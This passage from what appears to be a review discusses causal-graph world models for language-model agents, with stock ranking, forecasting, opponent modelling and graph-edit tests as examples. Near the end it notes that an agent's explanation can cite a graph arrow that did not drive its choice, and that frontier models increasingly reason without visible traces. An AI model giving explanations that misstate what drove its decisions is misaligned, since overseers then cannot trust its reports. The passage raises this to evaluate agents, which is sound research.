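CauProphet keeps a long-term store of causal claims and explanations. For each new task, it combines the relevant ones with current evidence in a smaller working graph. In one experiment, it searched for formulas to rank stocks by next-day returns, with feedback every half-year. The average correlation between its rankings and the actual ones was 0.051, compared with 0.041 for an agent that kept ordinary text notes.

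The text-notes agent did slightly better than CauProphet when formulas could use only trading volume. CauProphet's lead came from formulas that could use prices, and almost all of it came from one half-year in which the text-notes agent submitted a formula that did worse than random. Before that, the two had performed almost equally. CauProphet submitted the same price formula in all six periods, so its causal memory had little visible effect on that choice.

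In another test, agents answered 24 questions about unfolding news events. Before the answers were known, CauProphet's top choice was correct 28.6% of the time, compared with 21.3% for a standard agent. By the day each answer came out, both were right on 29.2% of the questions.

The ablations used a simulated drone game with three scenarios. Removing the long-term store, the working graph and the tool for comparing explanations lowered average survival by 8 to 10 points in each scenario, even though the agent kept its tools for causal calculations. The size of the effect is uncertain because each scenario had only three runs and the results varied widely between them. The ablations also removed all three parts together, so it is unclear whether losing the graph caused the drop.

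Two worked examples suggest that text may matter more than the long-term graph. In one, a user asked whether to buy a collectible toy now or wait. In the other, the agent analysed a classroom experiment on learning mathematics with AI, and correctly avoided adjusting for practice scores because AI use had already affected them. Both times, the agent drew a working graph but saved what it had learned as text and left its long-term graph unchanged.

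#### Modelling an opponent

Cao and colleagues tested SOM in a game where players choose a number from 1 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to 80% of the average. SOM's graph starts with an arrow from each observation to the opponent's move. After each round, a language model suggests beliefs that might have led to the opponent's move, such as an expectation about the average. SOM adds these to the graph and keeps the ones that come up most often. To predict the next move, the language model works through the graph one variable at a time.

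Their ablation adds one part at a time, which makes it more informative than removing everything together.

| Version | Prediction error | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 43.0% | 0.04 |
| Direct arrows from observations to the move | 30.4% | 0.19 |
| Intermediate beliefs added | 27.1% | 0.51 |
| Rarely suggested beliefs removed | 26.9% | 0.54 |
| Examples of successful reasoning added | 25.3% | 0.61 |

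Even the simplest graph improved the predictions considerably. The win rate rose most when the intermediate beliefs were added, although that step reduced prediction error by only 3.3 points. Perhaps small improvements in prediction matter a lot in this game, or the extra reasoning helped the agent choose its own number. Testing a version that did the same amount of reasoning with a scrambled graph would help to separate these explanations.

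The beliefs SOM attributes to an opponent may also be wrong. SOM saves a chain of reasoning as a good example whenever it leads to a correct prediction, but a false account of an opponent's thinking can still predict the right number. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the arrows represent dependencies inferred from observation, not verified causes. This may not matter for winning the game, but it would matter to someone who wanted to change the opponent's behaviour by changing one of those supposed beliefs.

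### Better graphs or better data

Agents with accurate graphs may do well because the evidence used to build the graph was good, not because they have a graph. Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (July 2026) separated these two explanations in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*. They trained 1,240 neural world models on records of simulated agents that had to cooperate, for example by passing each other in a narrow corridor.

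The records came mostly from expert behaviour, but the researchers replaced a share σ of the actions with random ones. In most of the models, an algorithm learned a causal graph from the records and used it to give more weight to the network's inputs that had stronger evidence for a causal link.

As σ increased, both the learned graphs and the predictions became more accurate. On one task, the error in predicting the results of unfamiliar behaviour fell by up to a factor of 100. But among models trained with the same σ, graph accuracy was unrelated to prediction accuracy, so these results do not show that better graphs led to better predictions. When the network could observe the whole environment, it predicted just as well without a graph.

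The random actions were therefore a confounder because they improved the graph and the predictions separately, much as the busy season brings both more discounts and more sales in the shop. If the owner let an agent set discounts by coin toss, the coin tosses alone might produce most of the improvement in prediction, though a graph would still be easier to read and correct.

The graph helped when the network could observe only part of the environment or when the layout changed. A corrupted graph was worse than none, especially for networks trained with a high σ. So the networks relied on the graph even where a correct one gave them no advantage.

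Learning from random actions can also take a lot of data. According to the paper's theoretical bound, the number of records needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1/σⁿ, where σ is the share of random actions and n is the number of agents. With three agents, halving σ would require eight times as many records.

These were neural world models, not language-model agents, so the result may not carry over to an agent that reads a graph in its prompt. Still, it shows that a fair comparison requires giving both agents the same data, including the same experiments, and varying only whether they have the graph.

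### Testing whether a graph guides action

An agent with a causal graph may score higher simply because the graph makes the prompt more orderly or leads the language model to reason for longer. To test whether the graph guides the agent's actions, researchers still need to edit it and check whether the agent's decisions change as they should.

For the shop, the test might use these edits:

| Edit | Decision the graph implies |
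|---|---|
| None | Never offer a discount |
| A discount adds 30 points in the slow season and still 10 in the busy season | Offer one only in the slow season |
| The chance of a stock-out after high sales falls from 0.6 to 0.2 | No change |
| The arrow between season and discount points the other way, with its numbers refitted to the same records | Offer one every day, if the agent has no calendar |

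The edit to stock-outs is a control, because the shop's profit figures do not include stock-outs. An agent that starts offering discounts after this edit is either reacting to the edit regardless of what it changed or misunderstanding the graph.

Reversing the arrow tests whether the agent uses the direction of arrows. The reversed graph fits the manager's records equally well but implies a 40-point effect, enough for a discount to pay for itself. An agent might sensibly reject this graph because it knows that discounts don't cause seasons, but it would then be relying on its own knowledge instead of the graph. Neutral variable names would make this less likely.

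The tester has to change every copy of the information. If the old effect of 10 points remains in the agent's notes, the agent may use that figure and appear to ignore the graph. The tester also has to repeat the test, because language models can give different answers to the same question. If an edit raised the share of runs with a discount from 10% to 50%, the tester would need about 17 runs with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

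Some of the experiments come close to this test. Ghosh and colleagues changed the graph and found that predictions got worse, but they mainly measured prediction, not choice of action. Yu and Lu changed the game's recipes, and ADAM's plans still worked once it had learned the new recipes. The language model's prior knowledge contradicted those recipes, so ADAM probably used its graph. A more direct check would be to change the graph but not the recipes, which should make the plans fail in predictable ways.

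Agents can consult a world model constantly without using it well, as Qian and colleagues found when they let agents try out actions in an exact copy of their environment. Llama 4 Maverick used the copy in 99.6% of tasks, yet its average success rate fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 used it in 21% of tasks, and its success rate rose only from 47% to 48%. Requiring agents to simulate before acting lowered average performance on all four tasks.

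Many agents repeated the same actions or kept revising their plans without making progress. They also tended to use the simulator to confirm one guess instead of comparing several options. Runs with more simulator calls failed more often, but difficult tasks might cause both the extra calls and the failures. The study tested simulators, not causal graphs, but a graph could be harder to use than an exact copy of the environment because the agent has to work out from the graph what each action would do.

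Asking an agent to explain its choice is not a reliable alternative to editing the graph, because the agent can cite an arrow that did not influence its decision. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Editing the graph reveals less when an ordinary program uses the graph to block unprofitable actions. If someone changed the effect of a discount to 30 points, the program would allow discounts, but the language model might still never propose one. The edit would then show that the graph determines what the agent may do, but not that it influences which permitted action the agent chooses.
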